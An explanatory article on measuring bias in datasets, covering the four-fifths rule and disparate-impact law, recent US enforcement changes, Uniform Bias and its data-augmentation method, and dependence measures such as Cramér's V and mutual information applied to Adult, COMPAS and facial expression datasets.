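The best-known use of the impact ratio is in US employment law. The four-fifths rule is part of the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which four federal agencies adopted in 1978. If a group's selection rate is below 80% of the highest group's rate, the agencies generally regard this as evidence of adverse impact. Under the Guidelines, a smaller gap can also count if it is both statistically and practically significant, and a larger gap may not count if it is based on small numbers. The agencies therefore use the 80% figure as a rule of thumb for enforcement rather than as a definition of discrimination.

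The legal doctrine behind it is disparate impact, under which an employer can be liable for a practice that falls more heavily on one group, even without intent to discriminate. The Supreme Court accepted this theory in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971). The employer required a high school education or a passing score on an intelligence test. Neither requirement was significantly related to job performance, and both disproportionately excluded black applicants. In 1991, Congress added disparate impact to Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, the main federal law on employment discrimination.

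A measured gap is only part of a disparate-impact case. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel sets out three steps in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026). The plaintiff must show that a particular employment practice causes a disparate impact. The employer can then show that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity. If the employer succeeds, the plaintiff can still win by showing that the employer refused an equally effective alternative with less impact. In *Wards Cove Packing Co. v. Atonio* (1989), workers at an Alaskan salmon cannery pointed to the high share of non-white workers in cannery jobs and the low share in other jobs. The Supreme Court ruled that these figures were not enough unless the workers also showed that a specific practice had produced them.

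Fairness researchers adopted the name and the ratio but not the rest of the procedure. Watkins and Chen (2024) describe the resulting metric, called "disparate impact", as an imperfect synecdoche for the four-fifths rule, meaning that a part has come to stand for the whole. *Common fairness metrics*, a guide to the Fairlearn toolkit, notes that people sometimes also use "disparate impact" as another name for demographic parity. The four-fifths rule doesn't apply to Adult, although its impact ratio of 0.36 is far below 0.8, because its rows come from a household survey rather than one employer's applicants, and no selection procedure produced the incomes.

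### US enforcement since 2025

The federal government has largely turned against disparate impact. According to JURIST's *DOJ legal opinion challenges EEOC ‘disparate impact’ policies* (2026), President Trump signed an executive order in April 2025 that told agencies, including the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, to make enforcing such claims a lower priority. On June 9, 2026, the Office of Legal Counsel concluded that the Uniform Guidelines were unconstitutional, though still in effect. In its view, they make employers liable for unequal outcomes alone, which pushes employers to take race into account to keep the numbers even. The opinion would limit liability to gaps that strongly suggest intentional discrimination, and it presumes that job requirements are job-related. A low impact ratio would then count for much less than it has under the Guidelines.

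The EEOC has since moved to withdraw the Guidelines. Its regulatory agenda projected a final rescission in November 2026, to take effect in January 2027, according to the National Law Review's *The EEOC’s Regulatory Agenda* (2026). Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported that the proposed rescission had gone to the White House for review. The law firm NT Lakis reported that the federal personnel office removed references to the Guidelines from its own regulations, effective July 31.

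Other agencies have taken similar steps. The Education Department dropped its disparate-impact standard for schools in July (ABC News, *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule*, 2026). The Federal Trade Commission has said it will no longer bring discrimination cases based on disparate impact, according to Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases*.

Title VII remains in force. According to the National Law Review, private plaintiffs and state agencies can still bring disparate-impact claims, and the EEOC's rescission would not bind other agencies. The statute contains no numerical threshold, so withdrawing the Guidelines would remove the federal source of the 80% figure, but anyone bringing a claim would still need to show a gap. Courts may continue to find the Guidelines' methods persuasive.

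Some of the data for measuring gaps may become harder to obtain. In July, the EEOC (2026) proposed ending a set of workforce reports, including one in which private employers with at least 100 employees count their staff by job category, sex, race and national origin. Employers would still be separately required to keep data on applicants and staff, but the agency would no longer receive those counts every year.

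### Rules for contractors, hiring tools and training data

The November 2020 rule of the Office of Federal Contract Compliance Programs made the impact ratio the usual measure and was more explicit about measurement than most rules. Before formally accusing a contractor, the agency generally needed evidence that a gap was both statistically significant and large enough to matter in practice. The agency relaxed these requirements in 2023. In January 2025, President Trump revoked Executive Order 11246, the source of the agency's authority over race and sex discrimination by contractors. The 2020 rule is now mainly useful as an example of how a regulator chose among measures.

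New York City's Local Law 144, in force since 2023, applies to automated tools that employers use to screen candidates for jobs or promotions. An employer must obtain an independent bias audit no more than a year before using a tool, and publish a summary of the results. The auditor calculates a selection rate for each category and divides it by the rate of the most selected category. If the tool produces scores, the auditor instead uses the share of each category that scores above the overall median. The city requires these ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and for combinations of the two, such as Hispanic women. Auditors may leave out categories with less than 2% of the data. The law sets no minimum ratio, so employers must publish a low ratio, but it does not by itself bar them from using the tool.

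Article 10 of the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires providers of high-risk systems, which include many tools for hiring and credit scoring, to examine their training, validation and test data for biases that are likely to harm fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination. Providers must also take appropriate steps to detect, prevent and reduce those biases. These requirements were originally due to apply to most of these systems from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay, to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring. Article 10 doesn't specify a statistical measure or a threshold, so a provider could examine a dataset with a mean difference, an impact ratio or an odds ratio.

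## The case for Uniform Bias, the shortfall from the overall label rate

Differences and ratios of rates compare one group with another, so an auditor has to choose a reference group. Uniform Bias compares each group with the whole dataset. Scarone, Viola and colleagues proposed it because they found existing measures hard to interpret (*A Principled Approach for a New Bias Measure*, 2024, an early version of their paper on data bias mitigation). In their view, an impact ratio of 0.36 shows that women are behind in the Adult dataset, but not what that means for the data. Uniform Bias expresses the gap as a share of the labels a group would have if label and group were independent.

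### Counting the missing labels

In the paper's hiring example, a company fills 200 jobs from 600 applicants, 150 of whom are women. If hiring were independent of gender, we would expect 50 of the hires to be women. If the company hires only 40 women, it falls short by 10, so the Uniform Bias for women is 10/50 = 0.2. If it hires 60, the Uniform Bias is −0.2.

Scarone and colleagues define the measure with rates. For a group s and a label y,

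Uniform Bias = 1 − (rate of y in group s) / (overall rate of y).

In the example, Uniform Bias is 1 − 0.267/0.333 = 0.2. Rates and counts give the same result because the expected count is the group's size times the overall label rate. In Adult, women's Uniform Bias for a high income is 1 − 1,179/2,594 = 0.55, so the dataset has 45% of the expected number of high-earning women.

The observed and expected counts differ by 1,415 people in every cell of the Adult table, but Uniform Bias varies between cells because it divides this gap by the expected count. Among men, 6,662 have high incomes and the expected count is 5,247, which gives −0.27. For low incomes, the values are −0.17 for women and 0.09 for men. Anyone reporting a Uniform Bias therefore has to name both the group and the label.

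The early version also includes a procedure that would create the gap. It starts from an unbiased dataset with the same margins and swaps a share b of the group's favourable labels for unfavourable labels from the other group. In the unbiased version of Adult, 1,415 of the 2,594 high-earning women would swap labels with 1,415 low-earning men. This procedure measures discrimination relative to the number of favourable labels the group would have under independence, whereas Žliobaitė's, described in the previous section, uses the largest gap that the margins allow.

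With two groups, anyone who knows the margins can convert Uniform Bias into the other measures. For example, the mean difference is the overall label rate times the Uniform Bias, divided by the other group's share of the dataset. For Adult, that is 0.241 × 0.545 / 0.669 = 0.196. The conversion isn't possible without the margins. Scarone and colleagues count this as an advantage, because Uniform Bias can differ between tables with the same impact ratio.

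### What the shortfall holds fixed

The number of missing women depends on what else may change. The table shows four ways to equalise the rates in Adult.

| What stays the same | High-earning women needed | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| Group sizes and the number of high incomes | 2,594 | 1,415 |
| Group sizes and men's incomes | 3,293 | 2,114 |
| All existing records, adding only high-earning women | 4,224 | 3,045 |
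| All existing records and the overall label rate | 3,042 | 1,863 |

Uniform Bias uses the first row, in which men lose one high income for each one women gain. This assumption suits a company with 200 jobs to fill, where hiring another woman means hiring one fewer man. It suits Adult less well, since the number of people who can earn more than $50,000 isn't fixed. An auditor who wants to know how many women would earn that much if they did so at the same rate as men needs the second row, which comes from the mean difference.

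The last two rows describe a different task, collecting more data. In the third row, the added women increase both the number of women and the number of high earners, so women have to reach men's odds of a high income. That requires a total of 9,592 × 0.440 = 4,224 high-earning women. The fourth row also requires 5,875 more low-earning men. A Uniform Bias of 0.55 therefore does not mean that adding 1,415 high-earning women would make the dataset unbiased.

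### Any group and any label

The formula needs only a group's rate and the overall rate, so it works for any number of groups and labels. A group can be a combination of attributes, such as white women, or ignore one of them, as "all women" ignores race. Scarone and colleagues contrast this with the odds ratio, which they say has no general version. Their values for the COMPAS scores are:

| Group | Low | Medium | High |
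|---|---|---|---|
| Non-white men | 0.083 | −0.117 | −0.290 |
| White men | −0.095 | 0.147 | 0.306 |
| Non-white women | −0.047 | 0.020 | 0.249 |
| White women | −0.123 | 0.198 | 0.384 |
| All men | 0.022 | −0.026 | −0.085 |
| All women | −0.078 | 0.092 | 0.304 |
| All non-white | 0.057 | −0.089 | −0.181 |
| All white | −0.102 | 0.160 | 0.325 |

The sign shows only whether a group gets a label more or less often than expected. Whether that is good for the group depends on the label. The −0.181 for non-white people means they have 18.1% more high scores than expected (5,175 against 4,380), and the 0.325 for white people means they have 32.5% fewer (1,648 against 2,443).

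When there are only two groups, one group's surplus equals the other's shortfall, here 795 scores. Dividing 795 by each group's expected count gives two values whose ratio depends only on the sizes of the groups. There are 1.79 times as many records for non-white people as for white people, so the second value, 0.325, is 1.79 times the first, 0.181. Scarone and colleagues connect this ratio with the rate of high scores being roughly twice as high among non-white people, but the similarity is a coincidence. The two ratios are further apart in the comparison by sex. Women's 0.304 is 3.6 times men's 0.085 because men have 3.6 times as many records, although men's rate of high scores is only 1.56 times women's.

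### An asymmetric range

Uniform Bias is 1 when nobody in the group has the label and 1 − 1/(overall label rate) when everybody does. This minimum is −3.15 for a high income in Adult, −7.9 for a high COMPAS score and −0.47 for a low one. A group at half the overall rate has a value of 0.5, while a group at twice the overall rate has −1, so shortfalls and surpluses are not on the same scale, as they would be with the logarithm of an odds ratio.

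The margins can narrow this range further. Adult has 7,841 high earners and 10,771 women, so even if every high earner were a woman, the value for women would only fall to −2.02. The margins can also make the upper limit of 1 impossible to reach. Only 19,311 of the COMPAS scores are medium or high. If non-white people had all of them, 19,722 of their 39,033 scores would still be low, and their Uniform Bias for low scores would be 0.26. The actual value of 0.057 is small compared with 1, but it is more than a fifth of the highest value possible with these margins.

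The two ends of the scale also cause problems in the early version of the paper, which applies the measure to nine public datasets on subjects from bank marketing to the age of abalone. The definition column in the table below shows each value recalculated from the published counts.

| Dataset | Records | Count in group | Expected count | Uniform Bias by the definition | Published value | Impact ratio |
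|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fertility | 100 | 10 | 10 | 0.04 | 0 | 0.75 |
| Kidney | 400 | 212 | 193 | −0.10 | −0.33 | 1.64 |
| Diabetes | 520 | 153 | 143 | −0.07 | −0.06 | 1.14 |
| Autism | 704 | 103 | 90 | −0.14 | −0.13 | 1.30 |
| Abalone | 4,177 | 883 | 651 | −0.36 | −0.16 | 1.62 |
| Default | 30,000 | 3,763 | 4,006 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.86 |
| Adult | 32,561 | 1,179 | 2,594 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.36 |
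| Bank | 45,211 | 2,755 | 3,184 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.72 |
| COMPAS | 60,843 | 11,552 | 8,595 | −0.34 | −0.27 | 1.85 |

The COMPAS row merges medium and high scores and compares African Americans with everyone else. The published value for Fertility is zero because the expected count was rounded from 10.4 to 10. In the five datasets where the group has a surplus, the published value is the other group's shortfall with a minus sign. In Kidney, for example, the group has 10% more cases than expected, while everyone else has 33% fewer (38 against an expected 57). Kidney has the largest surplus of the nine datasets by the published values, but Abalone does by the definition. The later version of the paper follows the definition for COMPAS.

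The Fertility row also shows how a group's size affects the result. The group makes up 87 of the 100 records, so it largely determines the overall rate it is compared with. Its Uniform Bias is therefore 0.04, even though its rate is only three-quarters of the other group's.

### Adding records to remove the gap

Scarone and colleagues wanted a measure that could guide data collection. They consider it unacceptable to change people's sex, race or address to balance a dataset, and deleting records can leave too few to train a model. Their method instead adds real records, which a data scientist would look for in public collections or buy from data brokers. A theorem gives how many to add for each group and label.

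The target is for every group to have each label at the original overall rate. In COMPAS, that means 68.2% low, 20.5% medium and 11.2% high scores for all four combinations of sex and race. Because the method only adds records, each group has to grow until the count of its most over-represented label is no more than that label's target share of the group.

To find this label, the method divides each of the group's counts by the total for that label. Non-white men have 47.0% of all low scores, 57.2% of medium scores and 66.1% of high scores. High scores are the most over-represented, so their count stays at 4,510. The method then raises the group's other two counts to 66.1% of the original totals for those labels, rounded down. This adds 7,933 low scores and 1,111 medium scores, bringing the group to 27,422 low and 8,254 medium.

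In general, if y* is the group's most over-represented label, its new count for any other label y is

(total for y) × (group's count for y*) / (total for y*), rounded down.

For the other three groups, low scores are the most over-represented, so the method adds only medium and high scores.

| Group | Low added | Medium added | High added | New total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-white men | 7,933 | 1,111 | 0 | 40,186 |
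| White men | 0 | 810 | 733 | 17,880 |
| Non-white women | 0 | 107 | 262 | 8,260 |
| White women | 0 | 357 | 308 | 6,093 |
| Everyone | 7,933 | 2,385 | 1,303 | 72,419 |

The dataset grows from 60,798 records to 72,419. Larger groups such as all men or all white people also reach the target, because their rates are averages of rates that already match it.

Rounding down makes the match inexact, but every rate is within about 0.02 percentage points of the target. The paper also considers an exact solution, which needs 182,394 additions instead of 11,621. It gives each of the four groups as many records of every label as the whole original dataset has, so each group ends up with 60,798 records.

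The method preserves the overall label frequencies. After the additions, every group has a given label at that label's original overall rate. The new overall rate is an average of these equal group rates, so it is unchanged, however large each group is. Scarone and colleagues consider this property important because most learning algorithms and statistical methods depend on assumptions about how their input data is distributed.

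Women's share of the COMPAS records falls from 21.9% to 19.8%, and non-white men's rises from 51.2% to 55.5%, so a data scientist who also cares about representation would have to check it separately.

The paper calls its solution minimal, but it is minimal only among solutions that keep the label frequencies. For Adult, the same formula would add 1,863 high-earning women and 5,875 low-earning men, 7,738 records in all. Adding 3,045 high-earning women alone would also equalise the rates, but would raise the overall label rate from 24.1% to 30.6%. Preserving the label frequencies therefore requires adding about two and a half times as many records.

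The paper's motivating example shows why someone might accept other combinations. A bank wants to use Adult to predict loan repayment but can find at most 3,000 more high-earning women, slightly fewer than it needs. If it also finds 4,500 low-earning men, it needs only 2,077 more high-earning women. The early version lets users assign a cost to each kind of record and set a budget, so they can compare partial corrections when a full one exceeds their budget.

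Finding suitable records may be harder than calculating how many are needed. The COMPAS dataset would need 7,933 more low scores for non-white men, but ProPublica's data already covers everyone Broward County assessed in the period, so the extra records would have to come from another place or time. The collector would also be choosing records by race, sex and score together. The resulting dataset could be useful for training a model, but it would no longer show how COMPAS scored defendants in Broward County.

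### Targets other than zero

Experts may decide that part of a gap is not discrimination. For such cases, Scarone and colleagues allow a target K for each group and label, which is the desired ratio of the group's rate to the overall rate. The usual condition is K = 1. The early version imagines a university entrance test with a strong focus on mathematics, where past results lead the analyst to expect arts students to pass at a quarter of the overall rate. The measure then becomes

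Uniform Bias = 1 − (group's rate) / (K × overall rate).

If arts students pass at a fifth of the overall rate, Uniform Bias is 0.8 with K = 1 and 0.2 with K = 0.25. The targets for one group can't all be set independently, because the group's rates for the different labels must add up to 100%.

For COMPAS, the paper removes the racial difference within each sex but keeps the difference between the sexes. It adds 8,683 records, bringing the total to 69,481. About 67% of scores are then low for men of both races, and about 74% for women of both races. A small racial gap remains overall, with high scores in 11.4% of non-white people's records and 11.1% of white people's. This is because women have lower scores on average and make up a larger share of the white records, so equal rates within each sex don't produce equal rates overall. The paper sets the overall target for each race at K = 1,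 but the results in its table only approximately meet it.

Changing the target can also remove a measured gap without changing the data. Women's value of 0.304 for high scores becomes zero if experts set K at 0.696, and the paper suggests that sociologists might reasonably make a similar choice. Readers therefore need to know the target and the reasons for it to interpret a value of zero.

### Models trained on the adjusted data

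Scarone and colleagues tested whether their additions make models less accurate. They used Adult, COMPAS and Default, a dataset on missed credit card payments in Taiwan. They split each dataset at random, treated one part as the biased starting data and used the rest as a source of real records to add. They then drew a sample of the original size from the adjusted data, so that any improvement could not come from having more training data. They tested six kinds of model and reported one for each dataset, noting that the others gave similar results.

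| Dataset | Model reported | Result with adjusted data |
|---|---|---|
| Adult | Gradient-boosted decision trees | Clearly higher accuracy when label frequencies stay the same, slightly higher precision, slightly lower recall |
| Default | Extra Trees | Similar performance, with slightly higher accuracy when label frequencies change |
| COMPAS, three labels | AdaBoost | Better accuracy, precision and recall |

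Precision is the share of a model's positive predictions that are correct, and recall is the share of actual positives that it finds. The results suggest that equalising the label rates need not make a model less accurate, at least on these datasets. But as the paper describes it, each model was trained on 80% of a sample and tested on the remaining 20%. Models trained on adjusted data were therefore also tested on adjusted data, and their higher scores may partly reflect an easier test. Changing the label frequencies can by itself change a model's score. For example, always predicting a low income is correct for 75.9% of Adult, but for only 69.4% after 3,045 high-earning women are added.

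The experiments also can't show that Uniform Bias is better than other measures. All the measures indicate no gap under the same condition, so the adjusted datasets would count as unbiased by any of them. The paper doesn't report how evenly the models' predictions treated the groups, and it leaves the relation between a group's bias in the data and a model's performance on that group to future work.

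### Lift and reweighing

The early version calls Uniform Bias the first interpretable bias measure computable directly from a dataset, and the later one calls it the first such measure to handle intersectional groups and several labels. The formula has clear predecessors, however. Uniform Bias is one minus the lift, a standard measure in rule mining, which searches databases for things that occur together. The lift here is a group's rate for a label divided by the overall label rate. In supermarket data, a lift of 2 for bread and butter means that shoppers buy both twice as often as they would if the two purchases were independent.

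Ruggieri and colleagues had also applied the ratio to discrimination. Their extended lift is the same quantity when the context is the whole dataset. Scarone and colleagues list extended lift among existing measures, although they calculate it for the better-off group.

Conviction, another rule-mining measure, comes even closer to a count of missing people. Brin, Motwani and colleagues introduced it in *Dynamic itemset counting and implication rules for market basket data* (1997), according to *A Comparison of Commonly Used Interest Measures for Association Rules*. Conviction is the number of exceptions to a rule expected if the rule's two parts were independent, divided by the actual number. For the rule "if a person is a woman, then her income is low", the exceptions are high-earning women, so the conviction is 2,594/1,179 = 2.2. Uniform Bias is one minus the reciprocal of conviction.

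Reweighing, which Kamiran and Calders described in 2012, uses the same comparison of expected and actual counts to remove discrimination from training data without changing any labels. Each record's weight is the expected probability of its combination of group and label divided by the observed probability, which is the reciprocal of the lift. In Adult, high-earning women get a weight of 2.20, high-earning men 0.79, low-earning women 0.85 and low-earning men 1.09. With these weights, the 1,179 high-earning women count as 2,594, and every combination of group and label matches its expected count. Holistic AI, which makes auditing software, describes the weight in its documentation as reflecting how far a record has been "deprived or favored". Scarone and colleagues interpret their measure similarly.

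Reweighing preserves the label frequencies and the group sizes, and needs no new data. But it can only give more weight to people already in the dataset. If no women in the dataset had a high income, there would be nobody to reweight, though a search for real records could still find some. Every high-earning woman also gets the same weight, whatever her age or education. Liang, Hsieh and Lee refine the method by also using non-sensitive attributes. *FairWASP* (2023) points out that many weighting methods don't guarantee how far they alter the data's distribution, and chooses weights that keep the change small.

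The stronger part of the paper's claim to novelty is its mitigation theorem, which gives the number of records to add and bounds the rounding error. The paper's claim about several groups and labels needs qualifying, because Scarone and colleagues cite a survey of 341 publications on bias mitigation and find one in it that handles both non-binary sensitive attributes and more than two labels. That publication, *A Reduction to Binary Approach for Debiasing Multiclass Datasets* (Alabdulmohsin, Schrouff and Koyejo, 2022), measures bias by the largest difference between groups in the average value of any label. In its small example, the average values of three labels are 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2 in one group and 1, 0 and 0 in the other, so the bias is 3/4.

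That measure already covered the general case, but it gives only the largest gap. Uniform Bias gives a separate value for every group and label, so it shows that white women have 38% fewer high scores than expected. However, it also produces the 24 values in the COMPAS table above, and the paper gives no rule for combining them.

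## The case for one number that covers the whole table

A single number can measure how strongly the label depends on the group across the whole table, replacing separate values for every group and label. Dominguez-Catena, Paternain and Galar (2022) take this approach in *Assessing Demographic Bias Transfer from Dataset to Model*, which covers facial expression recognition, the sorting of face photographs by emotion. Most fairness measures require choosing a favourable label and a privileged group. But neither "surprised" nor "sad" is a favourable label, and an auditor may want to protect several groups at once. A measure of dependence requires neither choice, because it counts any departure from independence in any cell.

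### Cramér's V

Cramér's V starts from the chi-squared statistic, χ². For each cell, we square the difference between the actual count O and the expected count E, divide by E, and add up the results to get χ². Because χ² grows with the size of the dataset, we then divide it by the number of records, n.

The result is closely related to Uniform Bias, which is (E − O)/E for each cell. The cell's contribution to χ², (O − E)²/E, is therefore E times its squared Uniform Bias. E/n is the group's share of the dataset times the label's share, so

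χ²/n = sum over all cells of (group share) × (label share) × (Uniform Bias)².

The weights add up to 1, which makes χ²/n a weighted average of squared Uniform Bias. Without the squaring, shortfalls and surpluses would always cancel out to zero. For Adult, the calculation is:

| Cell | Group share × label share | Uniform Bias | Squared | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women, high income | 0.080 | 0.545 | 0.298 | 0.0237 |
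| Men, high income | 0.161 | −0.270 | 0.073 | 0.0117 |
| Women, low income | 0.251 | −0.173 | 0.030 | 0.0075 |
| Men, low income | 0.508 | 0.086 | 0.007 | 0.0037 |
| Total | 1.000 | | | 0.0466 |

For G groups and K labels, Cramér's V is

V = √( (χ²/n) / min(G − 1, K − 1) ).

The divisor is the largest value χ²/n can have in a table of that size, so V ranges from 0 to 1. With two groups and two labels, the divisor is 1, so V for Adult is √0.0466, or 0.22.

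In a two-by-two table, V is the ordinary correlation coefficient without its sign, and also the geometric mean of two differences in rates. Men's and women's rates of high income differ by 0.196. Women make up 38.8% of low earners and 15.0% of high earners, a difference of 0.238. Multiplying 0.196 by 0.238 and taking the square root gives 0.216 again.

Dominguez-Catena and colleagues, in their 2023 survey of dataset measures, cite thresholds for interpreting V. When the divisor is 1, an association is weak below 0.1, medium below 0.3 and strong below 0.5. For larger tables, the thresholds are divided by the square root of the divisor. Adult's V of 0.22 counts as medium, even though women have only 45% of the high incomes expected under independence. With Adult's margins, V would be only 0.40 if no woman had a high income, so 0.22 is more than half of the largest value possible in that direction.

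### Mutual information

Pointwise mutual information is the logarithm of the lift, which is a cell's actual share of the dataset divided by its expected share. The lift equals one minus Uniform Bias. In Adult, pointwise mutual information is −0.79 for high-earning women, 0.24 for high-earning men, 0.16 for low-earning women and −0.09 for low-earning men. Unlike Uniform Bias, it is equally far from zero when a cell has half its expected count (−0.69) and when it has twice that count (0.69).

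Mutual information is the average of these pointwise values, weighted by each cell's actual share of the dataset. It is zero only under independence, and for Adult it is 0.026. It measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about the other, with uncertainty measured as entropy. (A conditional version holds other attributes fixed.)

Several measures rescale mutual information to run from 0 to 1. Theil's U divides it by the entropy of one of the two variables, so its value depends on which one we want to predict. In Adult, knowing a person's sex removes 4.7% of the uncertainty about income, while knowing income removes 4.1% of the uncertainty about sex. Normalised mutual information divides it by the entropy of the two variables taken together, which gives 0.022 for Adult.

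Adult's V is about ten times its normalised mutual information, mainly because the two measures respond differently to the size of the gaps. If u is a cell's Uniform Bias and w its weight in the table above, the cell contributes w(1 − u)ln(1 − u) to mutual information. When u is small, this is approximately w(−u + u²/2). The weighted values of u add up to zero, so only the squared terms remain, and

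mutual information ≈ ½ × χ²/n.

For Adult, the approximation gives 0.023, and the exact value is 0.026. Halving every gap in a table halves V but reduces mutual information to about a quarter, so a normalised value of 0.02 can look negligible even when the gaps are large.

### Total variation and the largest gap

Total variation distance is half the sum of the absolute differences between two distributions. For two groups, it is the share of one group's labels that would have to change to match the other group's distribution. With two labels, it equals the mean difference, ignoring the sign. In the COMPAS data, men's and women's rates differ by 6.8 points for low scores, 2.4 for medium and 4.4 for high, so the total variation distance is half the sum, or 6.8 points.

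*DSAP* (Dominguez-Catena, Paternain and Galar, 2023) compares labels instead of groups. For each label, it calculates the similarity between the mix of groups under that label and the mix under all the others, as one minus the total variation distance, and then averages over the labels. In Adult, the similarity is 0.76, because women's share of high earners differs from their share of low earners by 0.24. The same calculation can compare a dataset's mix of groups with an ideal mix. This puts under-representation and dependence on a common scale, whereas existing measures of the two have different ranges.

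An auditor can also report the worst case by using the largest gap, the measure from *A Reduction to Binary Approach for Debiasing Multiclass Datasets*:

max over labels of (highest group rate − lowest group rate).

For the four COMPAS groups, the gaps are 14.0 points for low scores, 6.5 for medium and 7.6 for high, so the measure is the largest gap, 0.14. The paper uses the maximum because an average over labels, like an average over groups, can hide a severe gap. However, the maximum here comes from low scores, while the ratio between the groups' rates is much larger for high scores.

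Having more labels tends to make the largest gap smaller, because each group's rates must add up to 100% and are therefore lower on average. When the paper uses Adult's 16 education levels as the labels, the largest gap between the sexes is only 5 points, but the average rate is itself about 6%. Sampling error has the opposite effect, because the maximum of many noisy gaps tends to be larger than the maximum of a few. Estimates for rare labels are especially unreliable.

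The same paper shows why correcting each label separately may not be enough. In one experiment on synthetic data, this approach reduced the largest gap to less than 0.01, but each person's probabilities for the different labels no longer summed to 1. Rescaling them to sum to 1 increased the largest gap to over 0.22.

The table below compares V with the largest gap. It includes AffectNet, a collection of facial photographs from internet searches. The AffectNet counts come from *Biased Heritage* (Dominguez-Catena, Paternain and colleagues, 2025) and cover 282,853 training images and seven expressions. The FairFace model estimated each person's apparent gender and race. Random errors in those estimates would tend to make the dependence look weaker than it is.

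| Dataset and grouping | Groups | Labels | χ²/n | Cramér's V | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, sex | 2 | 2 | 0.0466 | 0.216 | 0.196 |
| COMPAS, sex | 2 | 3 | 0.0046 | 0.068 | 0.068 |
| COMPAS, race | 2 | 3 | 0.0135 | 0.116 | 0.108 |
| COMPAS, sex and race | 4 | 3 | 0.0186 | 0.096 | 0.140 |
| AffectNet, gender | 2 | 7 | 0.0380 | 0.195 | 0.171 |
| AffectNet, race | 7 | 7 | 0.0099 | 0.041 | 0.145 |

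Splitting the two racial groups in COMPAS by sex increases χ²/n, but V falls from 0.116 to 0.096 because its divisor rises from 1 to 2. An auditor who used V alone might conclude that the more detailed table had less disparity.

The two measures also differ on AffectNet, where V is almost five times as high for gender as for race but the largest gaps are similar. White people appear in 68% of the images, so their rates are close to the overall label rates, and V gives the smaller groups little weight. The largest gap for race is between white people, who have the happy label in 49.1% of their images, and Middle Eastern people, who have it in 34.6%. V better describes dependence across the whole dataset, but the largest gap is more useful for finding out whether any group is far from the others.

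### Agreement across facial expression datasets

Dominguez-Catena and colleagues tested whether the choice of dependence measure matters in practice. They collected 20 facial expression datasets published between 1998 and 2020, ranging from about 200 to more than 290,000 images. They used FairFace to estimate age, gender and race, and measured how strongly each attribute was associated with the expression labels. The measures were V, normalised mutual information, Theil's U in both directions, and two other coefficients based on chi-squared, Tschuprow's T and Pearson's contingency coefficient.

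The researchers compared the measures' rankings of the datasets using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical. They averaged the results over the three attributes. The lowest correlation between any two measures was 0.91, for the two directions of Theil's U. They concluded that any of the measures was sufficient for comparing datasets, but recommended V because it has established thresholds, its values were more spread out, and it can reach 1 even when the numbers of groups and labels differ.

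Much of this agreement follows from the formulas. V, Tschuprow's T and Pearson's coefficient all rise with χ²/n, so they must rank tables of the same dimensions identically. The other measures are mutual information divided by different entropies, and mutual information is roughly half of χ²/n when the gaps are small. In many of the laboratory datasets, the labels also had almost no association with any attribute, because each participant had posed every expression. All the measures would place these datasets near the bottom.

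The study is therefore good evidence that an auditor ranking similar datasets can use any of these six measures. It did not compare them with odds ratios or the largest gap, and the AffectNet results above suggest that the largest gap can lead to a different conclusion.

### Effects on trained models

A measure of dependence is more useful if it also predicts how unevenly a trained model will perform across groups. The 2022 study found some support for this in AffectNet, where normalised mutual information was higher for gender (0.0089) than for race (0.0021). Dominguez-Catena and colleagues trained models on data with equal numbers of men and women for every expression, and on data with equal numbers from each racial group. They measured how far each group's recall fell below that of the best-recognised group, averaged over expressions. Balancing gender reduced this disparity to 0.091, compared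 with 0.157 for a random sample of similar size. Balancing race did not reduce it (0.297 against 0.284).

*Biased Heritage* tested the relationship by creating biased versions of AffectNet. The researchers balanced the groups within each expression, separately for gender and race. They then changed one group's share throughout the dataset, only among happy faces, or in opposite directions among angry and sad faces. They trained 198 models, covering 11 levels of bias with three repetitions each, and measured the models' bias in seven ways.

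V had a rank correlation of more than 0.53 with all seven measures. The highest, 0.70, was with a measure based on how often the model predicted each expression for different groups. Measures of overall group imbalance had correlations between -0.15 and 0.15 across all the experiments, but their highest correlation was 0.83 in the experiments that changed only group sizes. Dominguez-Catena and colleagues concluded that avoiding associations between groups and particular expressions should take priority over balancing the groups overall.

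However, V was not always higher for the more harmful pattern. It was higher when only the happy faces were biased, but most measures of model bias were higher when the angry and sad faces were biased in opposite directions. This is probably because V gives common labels more weight, while most of the model measures give every expression equal weight. In the gender-balanced data, happy faces make up 46% of the images, and angry and sad faces together make up 15%.

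The effect on a model can also be abrupt. In an experiment reported with the 2023 survey, Dominguez-Catena and colleagues varied the share of women among AffectNet's happy faces and kept the other expressions balanced. V fell steadily from more than 0.5 with no women to zero with an even mix. A model trained without any happy women recognised fewer than 40% of the happy women in the test images. Models trained on the other mixes, including those with few happy women and a high V, recognised more than 85%.

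### Finding the group and the label

A single value for the whole table doesn't show which group gets the less favorable labels. V and mutual information have no sign, and rearranging the rows or columns doesn't change them. If the low and high COMPAS scores were swapped, V for race would still be 0.116, but white defendants would have high scores more often than non-white defendants. These measures also ignore the order of the labels, so the difference between low and medium counts the same as the difference between low and high. According to the 2023 survey, other measures can be more informative when the labels are ordered or numerical.

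A low overall value can also hide a large gap for one group. AffectNet's V for race is 0.041, which is weak by the adjusted thresholds, but the dataset has only 680 images of angry East Asian people, compared with 1,441 expected under independence. It also has 44% fewer angry women and 18% more happy women than expected.

To find such combinations, an auditor needs a value for each cell, such as Uniform Bias or pointwise mutual information. Researchers often normalise pointwise mutual information by dividing it by minus the logarithm of the cell's actual share of the dataset. The result is −1 if a combination never occurs and 1 if the group and label only occur together. Dominguez-Catena and colleagues (2022) found that the most extreme value for race in AffectNet was −0.13, for angry East Asian faces.

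The normalised values can be hard to interpret when a combination is nearly absent. In FER+, another of the facial expression datasets, people aged 70 or over never had the disgust label and rarely had the fear label. The normalised pointwise values were −1 for disgust and −0.22 for fear, although both shortfalls were severe. The 2023 survey therefore prefers Ducher's Z, which was −1 and −0.9 for the same combinations.

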